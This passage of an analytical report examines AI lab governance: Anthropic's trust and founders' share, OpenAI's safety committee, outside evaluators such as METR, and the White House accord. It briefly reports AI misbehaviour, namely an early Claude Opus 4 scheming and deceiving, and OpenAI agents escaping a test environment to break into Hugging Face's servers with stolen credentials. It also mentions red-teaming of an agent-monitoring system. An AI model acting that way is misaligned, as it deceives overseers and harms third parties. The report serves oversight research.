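Anthropic argues that the usual corporate rules push directors towards stockholders' interests, which is dangerous when a product could greatly harm people who never bought it. It expects safety to be compatible with profit in most everyday decisions, and wants the trust to intervene only in rare decisions with extreme consequences. The trust could, for instance, make sure that leaders have a reason to test a model carefully even if a competitor releases first.

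The company also wanted to be able to fix mistakes in an untried design, so it let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Morley and colleagues call this arrangement a kind of failsafe that protects stockholders.

Critics thought stockholders' power over Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might make the trust worthless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that stockholders could overrule or abolish it on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. If a few large investors could reach the required threshold, the trust would last only as long as they tolerated it. Schelling's house buyer, who makes his price limit credible by betting a third party that he won't exceed it, would have the same problem if he could easily cancel the bet.

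Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for three years. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz still described the trust as opaque. Four days later, Anthropic published the registration statement for its stock-market listing, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement among the exhibits. This largely answers the complaint about secrecy, although critics had asked for the agreement for years and Anthropic released it only when it wanted to sell shares to the public.

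A second complaint is that the trust has been slow to use its powers. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* noted that the trust had not replaced two trustees who had left, one in December 2023 and the other in April 2024. The trust had also left a board seat unfilled.

Something similar happened in 2026, when much more was at stake. In April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), that should have given the trust's appointees four of the seven seats. But one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October.

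Of the six remaining directors, three were the trust's and three were not. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have decided the matter if the trust's directors had wanted to delay a model and the others had not. The trustees may have had trouble finding a good candidate, or may have trusted management enough not to hurry, but they went more than four months without the majority that was supposed to be their main power.

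Trustees who might later want a job at Anthropic have a reason to be agreeable, and a ban on owning its shares doesn't remove it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). He left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. His move doesn't mean he was lenient as a trustee. A one-year waiting period before trustees could take a job at the company, like the one for the Global Network Initiative's assessors, would place little burden on Anthropic.

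Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership partly supports this view. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The original five had included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher.

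The trustees have to choose good directors and know when to replace them, and someone who has run a central bank through a financial crisis may be well suited to that. They don't have to judge models themselves, but they would need to recognise a technical emergency in time to act on it, which is harder without a specialist among them or staff of their own.

The trust so far has no public record of opposing Anthropic's management on anything important. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. By the standard Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed, the trust's power is still unproven.

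### The founders' own special share

Shortly before the listing, Anthropic gave its founders a special share too. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders therefore control three seats and the trust four, and public investors can't decide any of them as long as the founders agree with each other.

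*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two limits on the founders' share. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary voting shares. The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

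The new share doesn't let the founders elect the trust's directors, and it may help the trust by making it harder for outside investors to take control. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees have their own Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Employees who go to work for a rival lose these shares, according to Rijo.

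This means the people who can override the trust now include the executives whose conduct it may need to correct. In 2023 critics mainly feared that investors would override it. If the trust's directors blocked a release that the founders thought essential, the founders could override the trust if they were united and enough employees agreed with them.

The need for employees' support is still a safeguard. Many people probably joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they might refuse to back a reckless decision. But they also own shares whose value could fall if the company delayed a product, so their support for the trust isn't guaranteed.

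Anthropic's trust will become more powerful if the founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company then. KSL reports that the board will also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms at that point, making the rest of the structure harder for investors to change. But the dangers Anthropic warns about could arrive much sooner, while the founders are still in charge.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee

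OpenAI's board has clashed with its chief executive, a kind of confrontation that Anthropic's trust has avoided. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to attract investors, but the nonprofit's directors kept control. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board.

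The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't run OpenAI without its staff. Many employees also had money at stake, because the company had been arranging a sale of their shares that valued it at about $86 billion. People without a vote can evidently defeat a board acting within its legal powers. Anthropic's trust is exposed to the same problem because it relies on directors having similar power, and Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote.

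It is less clear how far the dispute was about safety. Fortune says the dismissal was reportedly due in part to safety concerns. But WilmerHale, a law firm that examined the events for OpenAI's later board, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has also emphasised that Altman withheld information from the board. The episode is therefore better evidence about the power to remove a chief executive than about how such boards handle a dangerous model.

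In May 2024 OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied that the model was safe.

Later that year OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. This gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a say, because they can go to court to protect a charity's assets and purpose. After discussions with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October they allowed a revised restructuring to go ahead on several conditions:

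- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- When directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission and not stockholders' profits.
- The safety committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but may only observe the company's board.
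- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These conditions differ from Anthropic's arrangement in ways that matter for credibility.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation and committee |
|---|---|---|
| Power over a release | Indirect, through the directors it elects | The committee can halt it |
| Who chooses new members | Existing trustees | The foundation's directors |
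| Separation from the company's board | Trustees form a separate body | Most foundation directors sat on both boards in 2025 |
| Outside enforcement | The company and large, long-term stockholders | State attorneys general |

OpenAI's committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trust, and public officials can step in if OpenAI breaks its commitments. They have no equivalent role in Anthropic's trust. Morley and colleagues say that the company itself and stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the trust. This is an odd arrangement, because the trust is partly meant to protect everyone else from the company and its investors.

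But OpenAI's arrangement is much less independent. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the same people would often be supervising themselves. By the definition used earlier, a committee drawn mostly from the company's own directors is hardly an external body, even if it formally belongs to a foundation.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the committee has used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Publishing a yearly count of the releases it had delayed would give the public some evidence without revealing technical secrets.

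OpenAI accepted the 2025 conditions less freely than Anthropic accepted its trust, because it faced attorneys general who could have sued. But they had that influence only because OpenAI had voluntarily become a charity. Another lab could deliberately give a public authority the right to enforce its promises. That would be a stronger commitment than a private trust, though few founders would welcome it.

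### Why no rival has adopted such a trust

No other leading AI lab has publicly adopted a trust like Anthropic's, and none has publicly explained why in detail. OpenAI's foundation does a similar job, so the lack of one is most noticeable at Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI moved in the opposite direction in 2024, when it dropped the public benefit corporation status it had started with the year before.

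The best-documented refusal to grant this kind of independence is Google's, though it came before Anthropic's trust. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. As a parent company paying for expensive research, Google had little reason to give up control of the results. Anthropic's founders had an easier task in 2021 because the company was new and investors who disliked its terms could decline to invest.

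Investors also seem to dislike such arrangements. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let an independent board keep authority over the brand's social mission. After the brand decided in 2021 to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Jesse Fried, a law professor, told Fortune that he had assumed no one would copy this "ill-considered arrangement".

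Investor resistance can't be the whole explanation, though. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold a majority at its parent company, Alphabet. They could give a trust some of their power without winning over hostile investors. Anthropic also created its founders' share after it had raised enormous sums. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its shareholders to approve the plan. Investors will evidently accept unusual voting rules at a company they badly want to own, although they may prefer founders they know to unfamiliar trustees.

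The remaining explanations are inferences. The trust's share gives it power only over Anthropic, and rivals are unlikely to want a competitor's trustees, so the idea can spread only if they create similar trusts of their own. This has become easier now that the agreement is public.

Anthropic did little to encourage other labs to copy the trust when it introduced it. It said in 2023 that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate", which was reasonable for an experiment. But the company may also benefit from being the only lab with such a trust, as Ash did in the earlier example, and it describes the trust on the cover of its S-1. This could explain why Anthropic doesn't promote the idea harder, but not why no other lab has adopted it, since Anthropic can't stop them.

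Rival labs probably don't expect to gain much from creating similar trusts. The first lab to create one got most of the attention, and there is little sign that customers consider who elects a developer's directors when choosing a model. Informed outsiders also still disagree about whether Anthropic's trust can restrain the company, so copying it would improve a rival's reputation only a little. If the trust's directors successfully held back a profitable model against the founders' wishes, having such a trust would improve a lab's reputation much more. But other founders would also see more clearly how much control they would give up, which they have already seen to some extent from Altman's dismissal.

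## Outside evaluators that work with several AI labs

No other leading lab has adopted a trust like Anthropic's, but the evaluator METR has piloted risk assessments with five AI developers. METR lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Three other evaluators work with more than one lab. Apollo Research is a small organisation that mainly tests whether models deceive people. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies.

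### What each evaluator can see and publish

| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | February to November 2026 | Late 2024 to January 2026 | 2024 to January 2026 | 2024 to January 2026 |
| Labs granting access | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Terms | Internal models and non-public information | Private contracts | Voluntary testing before release | Voluntary testing before release |
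| Who pays | Donors | Usually donors and labs, for private evaluators | British government | US government |
| Who chooses the questions | METR, after talks with labs | Agreed with each lab, mainly about deception | Agreed with each lab, guided by national priorities | Agreed with each lab, guided by national priorities |
| Who may edit the report | METR writes it, but labs can redact secrets | Terms mostly private | Terms mostly private | Terms mostly private |
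| Can a finding delay a release? | Only if the lab agrees | Only if the lab agrees | Only if the lab agrees | Only if the lab agrees |

The table has gaps because most evaluators' contracts are confidential. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators got no more access than an ordinary user. The few with early access rarely had more than a few weeks with a model before its launch.

METR is unusually open about its terms with labs. In its pilot of February and March 2026, the labs could redact or anonymise their own secrets and saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit reports for approval.

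But METR admits that its need for good relationships with the labs affected the report. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report gave readers little help in judging which lab was the most careless.

Funding is less of a problem for METR than access to models. Its donors can't include employees of the leading labs, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But donors can't stop a lab that dislikes METR's findings from refusing it access to the lab's next model.

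A lab may listen to an evaluator even when it doesn't have to. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released. Apollo's advice was public and embarrassing, but Anthropic still decided whether the fix was good enough.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

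METR's most in-depth published assessment of a lab is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, a lab's abilities could grow faster than its safety measures.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

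METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

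Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

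This reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a lab doubled its pace would be valuable to its rivals, and people who worry about fast progress shouldn't want the method to spread. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed only such details, and its right to redact was much broader than the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would allow.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also kept control of its main conclusions. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw the same data might have reached a different estimate. A second evaluator with the same access could test this without revealing anything to Anthropic's rivals.

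METR also reviewed Anthropic's statements in its August risk report about how much AI was speeding up research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speedup was significant but not yet a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

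In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This public disagreement on an important question, with a lab it relied on for access, is better evidence of METR's independence than its donor funding is.

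According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's assessment led many people to expect faster AI progress. Many readers seem to have trusted METR's judgment without seeing the evidence. METR had built a reputation over several years, and a new evaluator publishing an assessment with the same redactions would probably have persuaded far fewer people.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

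An evaluator that interviews staff depends on their willingness to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about contact with METR.

In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers.

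OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly identify the information.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

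Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a real confidentiality rule, and that rule may have been hard to follow for someone whose job was to brief outside investigators. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the policy and the messages.

The researchers feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. Even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss Korbak, an employee who has read his account has a reason to tell METR less. OpenAI could reassure staff by giving them a written list of what they may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

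METR still published work done inside OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. But the testing may have ended before the dismissals, so we can't tell from it whether employees have since become more guarded.

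### Evaluators embedded in the company

Six days after OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the private information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic says it wants them to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

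Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. SecureBio and METR fit most people's idea of an independent evaluator better than Accenture, which has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture could still do honest work, but it has more to lose than an evaluator that does no other business with Anthropic.

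OpenAI seems to have come closest to matching this arrangement. It has promised to allow outside safety monitors inside the company, and the dismissed researchers urged it to keep that promise. METR spent three weeks at OpenAI on an exercise similar to one it had carried out at Anthropic in March. The OpenAI exercise covered one monitoring system, while METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic covered the pace of the company's research as a whole.

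METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no embedded work at Google or Meta. The two companies may have private arrangements with other evaluators, and both have since agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor. An auditor hired under that agreement won't necessarily get the access that METR had at Anthropic.

### Proposals for independent auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would go well beyond most current evaluations. Besides the models, auditors would see incident reports, meeting notes and records of safety decisions. To protect secrets, they could work in the company's offices or on devices it monitors. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

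The most demanding audits would also track a lab's computing power to see whether it had trained an important model without telling the auditor, but this isn't yet practical. An embedded evaluator can ask whether the lab has a secret model, but may have no way to tell whether the answer is complete.

The proposal would let companies redact the published report but send the full version to their directors and, in some cases, to regulators. This would be a useful addition to Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Even if the evidence must stay secret from competitors, someone other than the company's managers should be able to act on it.

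Brundage and colleagues want fees that don't depend on an audit's results, but they don't think this is enough if the auditor hopes to be hired again. Rules outside AI often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor might find it hard to stay below either limit because there are so few leading AI labs.

The paper suggests that insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy could pay the auditors instead. Insurers are a promising option because they lose money if an auditor misses a serious risk. The paper doesn't recommend any one funding model, since there is little evidence on which works best, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. The experiment in Gujarat supports paying auditors from a central pool, but only in combination with random assignment and repeat checks.

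They also want limits on the other services that auditors sell. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The consulting fees gave the auditor a second reason not to upset its client. An AI evaluator that also resells a lab's products would have a similar conflict of interest, even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

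Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing may be premature. AI companies rarely make precise claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment.

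This objection is serious because an auditor who confirms that a lab kept a vague promise has confirmed very little, as with Responsible Care's audits of management systems. But making the evidence public is also hard. At Anthropic, much of the most informative evidence was also what the company most wanted to keep from its rivals. Expert judgment of private evidence may be the best option for such questions, provided that more than one group of experts can see the evidence.

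### Why several labs let evaluators in

Labs may accept evaluators because evaluators inform them but can't bind them. METR's record fits this explanation. Four labs joined a pilot that let them redact secrets and leave without public notice. Only Anthropic has announced employee-like access for METR, a more demanding arrangement. But this kind of access is also newer, so other labs may need more time.

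A lack of binding power isn't enough to make an oversight body spread. Google's AI council and Twitter's Trust and Safety Council could only advise, and each served a single company. An evaluator's findings can also harm a lab. Regulators could care more about METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold than about a binding ruling on a minor issue. Labs seem willing to accept this risk as long as they can keep their secrets out of the report.

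Labs share the same evaluators because skilled outside testers are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of leading AI systems in January 2026. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20, while the British institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

These experts also give labs findings they can use. METR found new weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Other platforms could read the opinions of Meta's Oversight Board for free, but a lab can't find the flaws in its own security by reading about a competitor's. If labs use the same evaluators because experts are scarce, they may share fewer evaluators as the field grows.

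Government backing also helps, most obviously for the British and American institutes, because labs have good reason to cooperate with governments that might regulate them or buy their products. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. But Meta had not signed the code when Brundage and colleagues published their work in January, and it joined METR's pilot in February. The pilot also came before the White House agreements of late 2026. Government pressure therefore can't fully explain METR's spread, though Meta may have expected more rules later.

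There is less evidence that customers demanded evaluations. Labs often give few details of outside tests in the documents they publish with new models. Google DeepMind has often mentioned outside testing without naming the testers, though it named Apollo and the British institute when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. A lab that expected an evaluation to win customers would probably say more about it. Brundage and colleagues want government buyers to require audits and insurers to reward them, which would create some of the demand that now seems missing.

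Another advantage evaluators have over Meta's board is that no competing lab founded them. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and doesn't need one lab's permission to work with another. A lab that gives METR access therefore avoids the drawback that kept Birch and Cedar out of Ash's body in the earlier example, though it must still trust METR not to reveal its secrets to other labs.

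Together, these explanations account for METR's spread better than any of them does alone. Neutral experts offered labs useful tests that required little of them and left every decision in their hands. A lab could test how much keeping that control matters by promising not to release a model until METR had published its findings. If several rivals accepted the same rule, METR's lack of binding power would seem much less important to its spread than it does now.

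## Joint commitments and a shared self-regulator for AI labs

Until autumn 2026, AI labs mostly gave outside evaluators access through separate private contracts. On 29 September, six companies signed the same short list of promises at the White House, including one to hire an independent auditor. Three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were already planning a joint body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

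### Four promises signed at the White House

According to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), President Trump published the September document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI in general. It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

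The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
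3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that does none of this. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Under existing law, a company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit could face a deception claim, but one that openly ignored the accord would be much harder to pursue.

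Trump also suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He soon named a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force is the closest thing the six companies have to a common overseer under the accord, but the accord gives it no power to punish them.

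Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). This does not show that they reject outside scrutiny, since Amazon took part in METR's pilot risk assessments and both companies signed White House commitments in 2023 that included outside testing. The accord also does not cover Chinese developers, because all six signatories are American.

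### The dates set in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the signatories. The table combines dates from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* with Stan's list of the commitments.

| Commitment | Deadline | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | What it can do if managers ignore it |
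| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, who pays and when the work must end |
| Announce a plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | When the controls themselves must work |
| Set minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | How strict they are, and whether they match other companies' |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 (an aim, not a promise) | Whether outsiders learn what it concludes |

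The White House's December statement named no auditors. Because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", a lab might be able to meet the deadline with an organisation it already works with. METR had worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by then. Nvidia and SpaceX were not in METR's pilot, so they may have more to arrange.

The accord calls for an independent auditor but doesn't define independence. Anthropic already works with METR and with Accenture, which is its commercial partner, and either might count as independent. The companies will hire the auditor, which suggests they will also pay them.

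It is also unclear what the auditors will examine. In September the companies promised an assessment of whether their controls worked. The December statement says the auditor will "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. An audit that only confirms that a lab has controls, much like Responsible Care's audits of management systems, could miss a model that gets around them.

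The deadlines are also in an odd order, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it has to set the minimum standards for its controls. A good auditor could use that month to point out weak standards before the company adopts them. But the company writes the standards, so it could also set them low enough to pass the audit.

As Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore have an auditor for years before the auditor reaches any conclusion. A very early deadline might not be much better, since METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on essentially one question. A date for a first public summary would be more useful, but under the accord the auditor's reports go only to a committee of the company's own directors.

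### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a shared body before the accord. The talks began before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), so the project's existence is much more certain than its details.

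*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published by The Information, reports that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan's summary of the reports says they had first wanted a body under federal oversight. That version stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. These details come mostly from people who spoke to The Information anonymously.

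If this is right, the labs did not choose independence from government simply to avoid being supervised. The unnamed sources may have wanted to make the labs look good, but some public evidence supports their account. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI had published its own proposal for a federal framework, which would turn recent and pending state laws into national rules. However, a company can favour a federal law partly because it expects to influence what the law requires.

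The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, which could fill a large gap in the White House accord. If all six signatories chose from the Authority's list, none could meet the accord's terms by hiring an auditor with no relevant skills or an obvious conflict of interest.

But Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would then have to accept auditors approved by a body that three competitors founded. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta may now hesitate for much the same reason other platforms gave for not joining Meta's Oversight Board.

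Reports have not explained how the Authority would enforce its rules, get its funding or make appointments, though a working group reportedly considered several well-known people for chief executive. The choice of first chief executive matters less than who can dismiss and replace that person. Funding will be difficult with so few members. If the three founders split the budget equally, any one of them could remove a third of it by leaving.

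### What a law would add

The Authority is reportedly modeled on FINRA, the self-regulator that stockbrokers must belong to in order to stay in business. An AI company, by contrast, could leave the Authority and keep selling its models. Its customers might object, but no rule would make them stop buying.

FINRA also answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects brokers from unfair treatment and protects the public from a self-regulator that is too lenient with its members. The proposed Authority would have no such supervisor unless its founders arranged a substitute.

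A contract could help enforce joint commitments, as it did in the Bangladesh Accord. AI labs could sign contracts that let the Authority publish its findings, fine members or require them to delay a release. They could give an outside group the right to enforce those terms, so the members couldn't all agree to ignore them. A contract still couldn't bind a company that never signed it, and a lab with a valuable model might prefer to pay damages rather than comply.

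A statute can also protect a self-regulator from antitrust law, which limits agreements among competitors. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. Informal government approval offers much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had tacitly approved it. So the White House's support for the accord doesn't make every agreement the labs make under it legal.

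### Antitrust limits on joint oversight

The companies already faced legal risk when they signed. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

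Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let labs discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work need not wait for one. They may both have been right, because some kinds of safety work are much riskier under antitrust law than others. Sharing a method for testing whether a model helps people make weapons doesn't have to limit what anyone sells. An agreement to delay new models limits supply, and antitrust law exists to prevent such agreements.

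In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A good argument for their position is that executives who may legally discuss when to release their models will also learn about each other's plans, and could easily use a safety exemption to avoid competing.

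But guidance only shows companies what the government is likely to challenge. Unlike a waiver, it can't stop private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers from suing. A cautious company lawyer might therefore still object to a joint body with the power to hold back a release.

This gives the Authority's founders a reason to limit it to writing standards, certifying auditors and publishing reports, even if they would like it to do more. They could reduce the legal risk by leaving decisions about individual models to people with no stake in any lab, because competitors are harder to accuse of using safety to block a rival when they took no part in the decision. Independent appointments would help the Authority in court as well as with the public, though they would not guarantee that it wins a lawsuit.

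### Why six companies signed

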